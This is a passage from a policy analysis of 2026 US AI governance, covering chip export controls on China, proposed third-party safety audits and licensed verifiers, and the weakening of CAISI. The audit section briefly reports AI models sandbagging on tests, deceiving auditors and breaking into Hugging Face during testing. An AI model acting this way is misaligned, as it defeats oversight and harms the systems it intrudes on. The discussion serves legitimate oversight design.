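Compulsory review is harder to enforce on models released abroad. Hawley's bill forbids anyone to deploy an untested advanced system in American commerce, and counts an open-source release as deployment. But a fine would hardly deter a Chinese developer with no American business, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. In August, Rep. Ted Lieu pointed out that advanced closed models were already hacking other companies (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Like audits, reviews of American models would help mainly in the months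 before open models catch up, provided the reviews did not use up that time.

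## Do chip export controls hold across administrations?

Chip controls are the US government's main tool for slowing Chinese AI developers, and audits and reviews of American models would be more useful if those developers took longer to catch up. Advisers to Trump and Biden have agreed on these controls for longer than on any other part of AI policy, so the controls are the best test of whether such agreement lasts when a new president takes office or a sitting president changes his mind.

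### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets technical limits for chips, and a company needs a license to send a chip that exceeds them to China. Depending on the policy in force, officials either presume refusal or consider each application on its merits. A president can therefore loosen the controls by changing that policy, without changing the limits. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies and institutions that sellers need a license to supply with many American goods. Some American rules also cover products made abroad that rely on American technology.

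The main limit is on speed. Under a rule from October 2023, a chip needs a license if its total processing performance is 4,800 or more. This score is the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, built its H20 for the Chinese market to stay under the limits. The H20 does 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 148 × 16, or 2,368. That is about half the main limit and just under a second limit of 2,400, which covers chips as dense as the H20. Density is the score divided by the chip's area, or about 2.9 per square millimeter for the H20. A chip with the same score would need a license if its density reached 3.2. Nvidia's H100, its best chip of 2022, scores about 15,800.

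Processing speed only partly determines what a chip can do. Running a finished model for customers also depends heavily on how quickly the chip can fetch data from memory, and the H20 does this faster than the H100. So a chip can comply with every export limit and still be very useful to a Chinese developer.

### From machines to chips and back again

The first of these controls dates from 2019, when Trump's officials began working with the Dutch government to keep China from buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and which only ASML makes. Biden's officials kept that restriction and added the limits on chips in October 2022.

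In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which applied worldwide. It let about 18 close allies buy advanced chips freely, capped sales to most other countries and kept the bar on sales to China. The Trump administration stopped enforcing it that May. Feith (2026), who wants strict controls, grants in *AI and the American Dream*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, that there were some good reasons to drop the rule.

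But the administration did not formally replace the rule, and Biden's officials had made an older restriction on sales to Chinese companies' foreign branches part of it. For about a year, according to Feith, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwells, at home could apparently buy servers containing them through a subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS announced on May 31, 2026 that such sales needed a license. Nobody had argued for letting Chinese companies buy Blackwells abroad. The restriction seems to have lapsed because one administration had attached it to a rule that the next one disliked.

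The Trump administration deliberately reversed course on the H20 and H200. It blocked the H20 in April 2025, then allowed sales again in July. *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) attributes the change to months of pressure from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The AI Action Plan, which called for denying adversaries advanced computing power, also came out in July. In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200, which is as fast as the H100 and so scores more than three times the main limit. A rule published in January 2026 set the licensing conditions.

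Washington relaxed its policy a good deal, but few H200s seem to have reached China through legal sales. Feith reports that none had arrived by April. Commerce granted licenses in May, but H200 sales in China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Feith suspects that Beijing was partly responsible for the low sales. Some officials there may want Chinese developers to depend on Huawei, the country's leading maker of AI chips, and some buyers may be waiting for Blackwells or getting better chips by other routes.

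### What the experts asked Congress to do

David Feith, who criticized the Trump administration in testimony on June 11, 2026, had served in both of Trump's terms. He was a deputy assistant secretary of state for East Asia in the first term and senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council at the start of the second. The White House dismissed him and several colleagues in April 2025.

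Feith approved of the Trump administration's stated policy that the most advanced chips should not go to China, but said it had not carried the policy out. New additions to the Entity List in 2026 were on track for the lowest total in a decade. The administration had adopted a rule extending restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one, then shelved it after Beijing threatened retaliation. It had also undone a limit on remote access that Biden's officials issued in their last days. Feith was about as critical of Biden's team on remote access, because officials had known about the problem for years.

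He thinks chipmaking equipment may matter most, because imported chips give China computing power today, but the machines would let it make its own chips for years. American companies had been using loopholes to sell such machines from offshore, and Dutch and Japanese suppliers were selling China tools, parts and servicing.

Six days later Feith and 21 others asked the leaders of both parties in Congress to put five measures into the annual defense bill, the NDAA. Their letter, FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), credits Trump's first administration with the equipment controls and Biden's with the chip controls. The signers included Chris McGuire, who served on Biden's National Security Council staff, and two researchers from the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank that republished Buchanan and Ball's article.

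Most of the others work at conservative or hawkish organizations, so the list of names is modest evidence of agreement between the parties. The votes and sponsors in Congress are better evidence. In March, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 to approve one of the five measures, on tracking chips.

| Request in the June letter | Bill | Defense bill text of December 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Let Congress review sales of advanced chips, as it does arms sales | AI Overwatch Act | In the text, with a Blackwell ban of at least 18 months |
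| Stop Chinese companies from using American chips through the cloud | Remote Access Security Act | A requirement that Commerce license remote access |
| Verify where chips are and report diversions | Chip Security Act | In the text, as a duty to track chips |
| Align allies' limits on deep ultraviolet machines with American ones | MATCH Act | In the text, in a softer form |
| Punish distillation attacks on American models | Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Not among the reported measures |

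Distillation means asking a model a very large number of questions and training a rival model on its answers. Chip controls don't prevent it, because the Chinese developer needs only access to the American model. FDD Action's *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions* (2026) gives sanctions and penalties as the remedy. A White House memo acknowledged the problem in April, but Feith said no action had followed.

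### What the final text contains

A senior House Republican released the negotiated defense bill on December 8. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that it includes three chip-related measures. The bill was not yet law, but they expected the House to vote on it as early as that week.

The AI Overwatch Act is the most important of the three. Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who sponsored it, describes it as writing Trump's own restrictions into law. Under the provisions listed in WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026), a sale of a less advanced AI chip to a country of concern would go through these steps:

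1. The exporter applies for a license for that sale, because Commerce may not give blanket approval.
2. Commerce certifies to Congress that the export will not reduce American supply or divert factory capacity, break existing rules on who may use the chips and for what, or help unauthorized parties gain remote access.
3. Congress has 30 days in which it can block the license, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

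The letter modeled this on the review of arms sales, in which Congress has to pass a resolution to stop a sale and the president can veto it. If chip sales were reviewed the same way, Congress would gain information and time but would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

Faisal reports that the MATCH Act, the equipment measure, gives allies 150 days to align their controls. After that, the US government could apply its own rules to foreign machines that depend on American technology. The Dutch government had objected on behalf of ASML, which expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. An earlier version of the bill would have banned companies from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened it to allow servicing with American permission. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would still end exports of several critical tools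 that China can buy now.

The defense bill would guarantee the Blackwell ban for only 18 months. If Trump signed the bill in December 2026, the guarantee would end in June 2028, about seven months before the next president takes office, so the next president might not inherit the ban. The same bill would bind future presidents for much longer on Chinese vehicles, keeping them out of the United States until at least 2042.

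### The case against the controls

Chinese orders made up more than 20% of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022. Bloomfield and Gordon, who teach law at Fordham and Vanderbilt, compare the controls to a tax on the companies the United States relies on for its technological lead. They cite Federal Reserve researchers who found chip controls had cut American companies' market value by more than $150 billion. Companies with smaller markets also tend to spend less on research.

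Bloomfield and Gordon accept the usual argument that, in the short run, Nvidia can sell every advanced chip its suppliers can make, so losing Chinese buyers lowers prices but not output. They think market size still affects long-term investment. This seems right, although a fall in share prices does not show how much companies have cut research. They propose making the controls stricter and compensating the affected industries with research tax credits. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and would give public money to some of the world's richest companies.

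Industry groups want fewer controls. In September, the Information Technology Industry Council and others asked congressional leaders to keep the tracking bill out of the NDAA. They warned, according to Roll Call, that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control" would make foreign customers distrust American products. Huang (2026) argues in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that the United States is better off when the world's AI runs on American technology.

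A second objection is that controls push China to replace American chips sooner. The Federal Reserve researchers found that Chinese companies cut off from American suppliers turned to others, including Chinese ones. Feith answers that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without comparable controls, so it would pursue self-reliance in chips anyway. His examples make that likely, but they don't rule out that controls speed up the switch, because a Chinese developer that can't buy from Nvidia has a much stronger reason to help Huawei improve.

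The third objection is that restricted chips are smuggled into China despite the controls. Feith cites an independent analysis that estimated the chips smuggled through 2025 were the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a server maker, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to move restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. Huang told senators that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*. He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

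A Chinese developer can use the cloud to rent chips in a data center in Malaysia or Virginia and train a model on them without smuggling any hardware.

### What the evidence shows

The controls' largest effect has probably been to limit the chips China can make. Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, which is 0.9% to 2.3% of the American total of about 6.89 million. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still trails the four-year-old H100.

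Data centers show a similar difference. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch AI (2026) compared one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It estimated in November that the Chinese site had about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

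China has nevertheless begun to replace Nvidia's chips with its own. *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek already uses Huawei's Ascend 950 chips to handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. This is a real success for Huawei, but serving a finished model is less demanding than training one. Serving divides easily among many chips, while training a large model requires thousands of chips to work closely together for weeks. DeepSeek's announcement does not show that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's for training frontier models.

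China trails the US by much less in models than in chips. Bloomfield and Gordon put Chinese models only a few months behind, similar to the AI Security Institute's estimate of four to eight months for open models. If computing power decides the contest, as Feith believes, a country with so much less of it should be further behind.

Several things could explain why China lags the United States by so little. Smuggled and rented chips may give Chinese developers more computing power than production figures suggest. Distillation may let them copy abilities that cost American companies far more to develop. Chinese researchers may also have learned to use scarce chips very efficiently. The controls could still be working in all these cases, since China might have caught up completely without them. But the short lag is evidence against the stronger claim that denying China chips is enough to secure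 a long American lead.

Leakage looks like a bigger problem than substitution for now. If the middle estimate is right, stopping smuggling would have left China with a third less computing power, a far larger effect than any change in the H200 rules appears to have had. That suggests the letter's requests on tracking and remote access were at least as important as the ban on Blackwells, which had been official policy all along.

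### When the president and Nvidia want something else

The experts kept agreeing on chip export controls through two changes of president, but the controls held up much less well whenever Trump and Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China. Both presidents kept EUV machines and, officially, Nvidia's newest chips off limits to China. The Trump administration loosened the controls on the H20 and H200 within months, however, and the advisers who objected could only testify and write letters.

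Bloomfield and Gordon make a good case that companies have so much influence because they depend less on government money than they once did. In 1960 the federal government paid for 65% of American research and development, and NASA and the Defense Department bought every semiconductor made in the first four years of production. Companies did not want to anger such a large customer by objecting to limits on sales to the Soviet Union. By 2024 the government's share of research spending had fallen to 19%, and its purchases now make up less than 1% of sales at several leading technology companies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed how close companies are to policymakers when he accompanied Trump to Beijing in May 2026.

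Congress has followed the same pattern. In 2025 the Senate passed Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips, but Nvidia lobbied with White House backing to remove it from that year's defense bill. Banks says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three new measures to the next defense bill, and China objected (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By September, Senate Republican leaders had agreed to include chip measures in their version of the bill.

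Nvidia then lost much of its standing in Washington. Huang had had an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, and US officials accused her of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and Huang denies sharing sensitive information. Shepardson and Freifeld say the scrutiny that followed added momentum to the chip measures.

On November 16 Commerce released a rule that Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the first policy response to the scandal. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licenses for chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese parents. It also restores earlier license requirements and adds new ones for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,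 Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. Finally, it makes it harder for chip factories to treat orders from unapproved designers as exempt. Feith had asked for action on remote access and chip factories five months earlier.

At a Senate hearing on December 3, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said "that door must be slammed shut" on advanced chips going to China (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, agreed and blamed both the administration and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Mollman and Feldman report that Trump had still called Huang twice during Huang's brief absence as chief executive.

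The experts may therefore get most of what they asked for, but they needed a scandal as well as a good argument, and the bill goes little further than the position Trump had already taken. It bans Blackwells, which he says he opposes selling to China, and lets officials license H200s under closer supervision. The experts' agreement did not stop the H20 and H200 decisions, but it gave Congress bills that were ready to pass when the politics changed.

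### What would settle whether the controls work

The most useful missing figure is a count of the advanced chips in China, broken down by whether they were imported legally, smuggled in or made by Chinese companies. Tracking under the defense bill would help with new exports but would not find chips already there. Researchers would also need cloud companies to report how much computing power they rent to Chinese developers, and they would need Huawei's actual output, for which outside estimates differ by more than a factor of two.

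With those figures, researchers could fairly test the effects of the November rule and the defense bill over the next year or two. If Chinese developers' total computing power hardly falls behind, either chips are still getting past the controls or Huawei is filling the gap, and the figures would show which. If their computing power falls well behind and their models fall further behind too, that would strongly support Feith's view. But if their models stay only a few months behind despite the loss of computing power, either computing power matters less than he thinks or distillation is making up for the shortage. To tell which, researchers would need to know how much Chinese developers train on American models' answers. They would also have to compare the best models that companies in both countries have internally, because American developers hold back some of their strongest ones.

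## Who should check developers' safety claims?

American developers keep some of their strongest models to themselves, so most of what outsiders know about those models comes from the developers. Developers test their own models and publish some of the results, and CAISI examines some models under voluntary agreements. Buchanan and Ball want private experts to check the developers and the government to oversee those experts.

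A company's own staff know its models best and can test them throughout training without sharing trade secrets with outsiders. Anthropic, for example, learned from its own tests what Mythos could do. But a company that wants to release a model on schedule is a poor judge of whether to delay it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a release too soon, and warns that people in close-knit teams tend to keep their doubts to themselves.

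The paper is probably the best guide to the kind of audit that Ball and Buchanan want. It came out in January 2026, four months before the Times article, and Ball is one of its 48 authors, who do not all endorse every claim in it. Some of his co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which could win business as auditors, so they could gain from the paper's main recommendation.

### What auditors do

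Under this plan, auditors check whether a company's claims are true and whether its practices meet outside standards. They look at deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the model, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. An audit would run roughly as follows:

1. The auditor and the company agree on the scope, the level of assurance and the terms of access. Ideally, the auditor records in advance what it will test and what would count as a failure.
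2. The company opens up its models, including versions without safeguards. In deeper audits it also provides test logs, incident reports and records of release decisions. To protect its secrets, it can make auditors work on its premises or on monitored computers.
3. The auditor runs its own tests, repeats some of the company's and interviews staff about how they make decisions in practice.
4. In all but the lightest audits, the auditor confirms that the model it tested is the one customers use.
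5. The company reads a draft and can correct factual errors, but the auditor decides on the conclusions.
6. The company's board receives the full report, and the public receives a summary that gives the level of assurance. The conclusions lapse if the company changes something they depend on.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because an accurate finding about one product can mislead. A chatbot may be well protected while an internal version of the same model has fewer safeguards and wider access to the company's systems. Engineers may loosen a filter after the auditor has tested it, or the company may store the model's weights on a poorly guarded server. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, so an audit of only OpenAI's public products would probably have missed the danger.

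### Four levels of assurance

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At each level, auditors see more and take less on trust.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors see | What the level adds | What auditors can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system and a few internal documents | Outside tests for dangerous abilities | Gaps between written policy and practice |
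| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Test logs, safety records and staff in several departments | Repeats of the company's own tests | Problems in systems they did not sample |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, including their weights, and any decision or process | Continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware and facilities | Surprise inspections by several independent teams | Completely new ways to cheat |

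At the first two levels, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. At the top level, AAL-4, they do not make that assumption, and their work resembles verifying an arms control treaty. The paper suggests that AAL-4 could one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. In January they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be by mid-2026. They estimated that AAL-3 would be achievable in early 2027 at best and AAL-4 in late 2027, both only with heavy investment. The cost estimates are very uncertain, but money does not seem to be the main obstacle for companies that spend billions on AI. The harder problems are technical, such as proving that a company has not hidden a training run.

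### Checking one claim

Suppose a developer says its new model cannot materially help an attacker break into a company's network. The auditor would first have to make the claim testable, for example by defining "materially" as doubling a novice's chance of success. It would also ask whether the claim still holds if someone gets around the safeguards.

The developer's records show that the model, with its safeguards off, completed 2 of 40 practice break-ins. The auditor repeats the tests and gets the same result. It then gives the model better software tools and more time, and the model completes 11 of 40. The developer can then no longer say that the model lacks the ability, so its safety claim depends on the safeguards. The auditor would also check for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

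The auditor next sends the protected model 300 disguised requests for help with an attack, and the safeguards block them all. If 1% of such requests got through, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, but at a rate just under 1%, an attacker who tried 1,000 times could still expect to succeed about ten times. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the auditor would need to send about 3,000 requests and see them all blocked. Real attackers also learn from each refusal, so a fixed set of requests is too easy a test.

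Finally, the auditor reads the release records and finds that a few favored customers have a version with weaker filters. Comparing novices who use the model with novices who don't would give better evidence of how much it helps, but it would take longer.

An AAL-1 auditor who had seen only the public version might report that three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the model reliably helps with attacks. An AAL-2 auditor would have a good chance of also finding the customers' version. Neither could confirm that the model "cannot" help. The developer would have to replace its claim with a narrower one, which would be useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on the model.

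### Licensed auditors in the two federal bills

An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that the government licenses to check whether developers meet set safety goals. Fathom, a group that promotes the idea, wants a competitive market of IVOs. A Fathom member argues in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, published in the Washington Examiner, that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose.

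Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license independent verification organizations (IVOs) and could revoke their licenses, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office. Each developer would have to hire an IVO and give it access to internal material. State attorneys general could request the audit reports.

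On July 23 the two introduced a narrower bill that grew out of the draft, and it was still in committee in September. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) divides the larger companies into two tiers based on their revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion. A very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion.

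Large developers would publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow it. Neither the company nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. The company could pay the auditor, but the fee could not depend on the audit's result.

Very large developers would also have to hire an IVO to judge whether the plan is good enough. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the IVOs after reviewing their methods and independence from the industry. An IVO would lose its license if its methods became obsolete. It would also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless it could show that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. These rules give IVOs a good reason to be strict, but may also tempt them to fill reports with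 warnings to protect themselves.

The bill treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss would be $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model would pass easily, though many people would not accept that gamble. Under the bill, a private company would make this judgment, which goes well beyond checking whether a developer told the truth, the only task Buchanan and Ball clearly gave auditors.

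### What happens after a bad report

An IVO would report at least every six months, and sooner if it learned that an earlier favorable finding no longer held. After a regular report that found serious faults, the process would run as follows:

1. The IVO sends the report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot bury it.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or plans to do.
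3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the under secretary a summary that includes the opinion. It also publishes a redacted copy of the report.

The developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to file these documents. But the bill does not directly require the developer to make the repairs the IVO recommends. The under secretary would write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and much of the bill's force would depend on those rules.

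Emergencies would follow a separate procedure. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day.

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers could still be sued after passing an assessment. The bill gives immunity to the IVO, which victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. Brundage and colleagues support some legal protection for auditors, because a small firm might otherwise refuse to examine the most dangerous systems. They also warn against leaving victims with nobody to sue, which the bill avoids by keeping developers liable.

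Developers would gain in other ways. They could redact trade secrets, and the public could not obtain the IVO's confidential reports through freedom of information requests. States could not impose new audit, disclosure or incident-reporting rules on developers for catastrophic risks. To stop a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, officials would have to use the bill's emergency procedure, with its deadlines and court review.

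### The Illinois audit rule

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, with audits starting a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The act covers developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, and only the state attorney general can enforce it, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

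The auditor must understand frontier model safety and have no financial conflict of interest. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that the company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

| | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act, top tier | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves auditors | CAISI | Under secretary of commerce | Developer chooses, within limits on expertise and conflicts |
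| What auditors judge | Whether the developer follows its plan and whether the plan is adequate | The same | Whether the developer follows its plan and the law |
| Maximum fine | $1 million a day | $1 million a day | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) notes that the Illinois audits hold companies to their own standards. A developer that promised little could therefore pass more easily than one that promised a lot. Publishing the plans should discourage very weak ones, because customers and rivals can read them, but an auditor would have no duty to call a plan inadequate.

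Legislators in New York passed a similar audit requirement in 2025 but removed it after months of negotiations in which industry was heavily involved. Virginia has ordered a study of IVOs, according to DLA Piper (2026). The FRONTIER Act would probably override the Illinois audit rule. Companies in its top tier would face a stricter check instead, but companies with revenue above the Illinois threshold could avoid audits altogether if they had spent less than $1 billion on AI development.

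### The federal testing center

A government tester such as CAISI does not depend on developers for its income and can use classified information about weapons and foreign hackers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues credit CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release.

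CAISI has also compared Chinese models with American ones and published security flaws it found in DeepSeek's models. But it has only about 30 staff and less than $15 million a year, according to CNN. The Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, allow higher salaries and let CAISI charge developers and IVOs fees. The Cato Institute points out that CAISI would also evaluate models itself and check the audit results. The government would then have less need to rely on private auditors' findings.

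Nobody has to act on CAISI's findings, and in 2026 the White House reduced CAISI's independence. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as director, then replaced him with Chris Fall before Burns finished the hiring process. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, cites people familiar with the decision.

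CAISI's May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI marked a sharp change in the administration's approach, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A few days later, CAISI's announcement of the agreements disappeared from its website at the White House's request. White House officials said the announcement conflicted with Trump's planned executive order, CNN reported. In June, while agencies were carrying out that order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Some in the administration wanted to move the testing to the National Security Agency.

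Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected on June 26 in a letter to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross (Office of Sen. Ted Budd, 2026). He asked them to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA and publish as much research as possible. He argued that its findings help American companies avoid unsafe Chinese models. He did not ask for more money or for powers to compel developers.

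By October the center had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center.

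On November 8 the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked staff at the US center for AI safety to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026)). The center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Without published results, outsiders have little chance of noticing if someone changes a test result, though informal supervision does not prove that anyone has.

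A law could protect the center's budget and require it to publish. Licensing private auditors would still leave some political risk, because under the FRONTIER Act the commerce secretary would appoint the official who grants and revokes their licenses. Brundage and colleagues would rather have a nonprofit board oversee the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created to supervise financial auditors after Enron's accounting scandal. They suggest letting several governments appoint members to the board, which would make it harder for any one administration to control it.

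### Too few experts, and clients who pay

Many people who understand frontier models have worked for the developers or own shares in them. If the government excluded them all, there might be too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit, but would let recent employees work on narrow technical questions under someone else's direction. They would also train academics, who already have many of the skills auditors need.

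The shortage of experts looks manageable in size, at least at first. If five developers each needed two assessments a year, and each assessment took ten people four months, the work would add up to 400 person-months, or about 33 full-time experts, roughly as many as CAISI's whole staff. Finding 33 people who are independent and good enough could still take years. The FRONTIER Act allows for this delay by starting its IVO requirement one year after the government licenses the first IVO with room for a client. The risk is that if none ever qualified, very large developers would never have to undergo the assessment.

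Payment is a harder problem, because an auditor that depends on a developer's fees may go easy on that developer to keep the work, even if the fee for each audit does not depend on the result. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees can raise doubts about the firm's independence. An auditor that worked only for five frontier developers would get an average of 20% of its fees from each, so it would need many other clients to stay below those levels.

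The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to disclose their funding and would have Congress's audit office report on their independence every year. The under secretary could order another assessment to check an IVO's findings. These protections would be useful, but developers would still choose their own IVOs. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the auditors. Brundage and colleagues do not settle on a system, but they call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, and at AAL-3 they would not let developers pay their auditors.

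### The cost to small developers

Audits are another fixed cost that is hardest for small companies to afford, but the thresholds in these laws mostly avoid this problem by exempting smaller companies. A $1 million audit would cost a company just above the Illinois threshold 0.2% of its revenue. The FRONTIER Act's lower tier covers only companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI. Three annual audits at $600,000 each would cost $1.8 million, or less than 0.2% of that amount.

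Small developers could still face audits even if no law requires them. Brundage and colleagues want government buyers to require audits, especially for health and defense, and insurers may do the same. A start-up might then need an audit to sell to the Defense Department. Buyers could reduce this burden by requiring less extensive audits for less capable models.

Size thresholds would still miss a small company's dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them, so covering such a model would require a new law.

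### Would auditors find what developers miss?

British and American government testers have found safety problems in AI models before release, which is the best evidence so far that outsiders with good access can add something to developers' own checks. It is weaker evidence that private auditors would help, because they would have different incentives and might not have the same information about threats.

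In a fair trial, the developer would seal a list of known flaws before the auditor started work. A third party could later compare that list with the auditor's findings and count the serious flaws that only the auditor had found. A second audit team with the same access could show whether the conclusions depended on who did the audit.

The overlap between the lists can also help estimate how many flaws both sides missed. Suppose the developer finds 20 flaws and the auditor finds 15, including 10 that the developer had found. If the auditor caught half of all the flaws, as it did with the ones the developer found, there are about 30 in total. Together, the two sides found 25 different flaws, so they missed about five.

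That estimate would be too low if the developer and the auditor tend to find the same easy flaws. To check, the developer could let a third party plant some that are hard to find, such as a disabled filter or an unrecorded training run, and see how many the auditor catches. A clean report from an auditor that missed most of them should not count for much. If auditors regularly caught the planted flaws and also found real ones missing from developers' sealed lists, the case for compulsory audits would be much stronger.

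## Can presidential discretion replace a law?

A president can act against a developer without an auditor's report or an act of Congress. In 2026 the Trump administration restricted frontier developers through purchasing rules, export controls and private requests, although Congress had passed no law on frontier AI.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The first clash was over military contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label intended for firms that answer to foreign adversaries. He and Trump demanded that other government contractors stop doing business with it.

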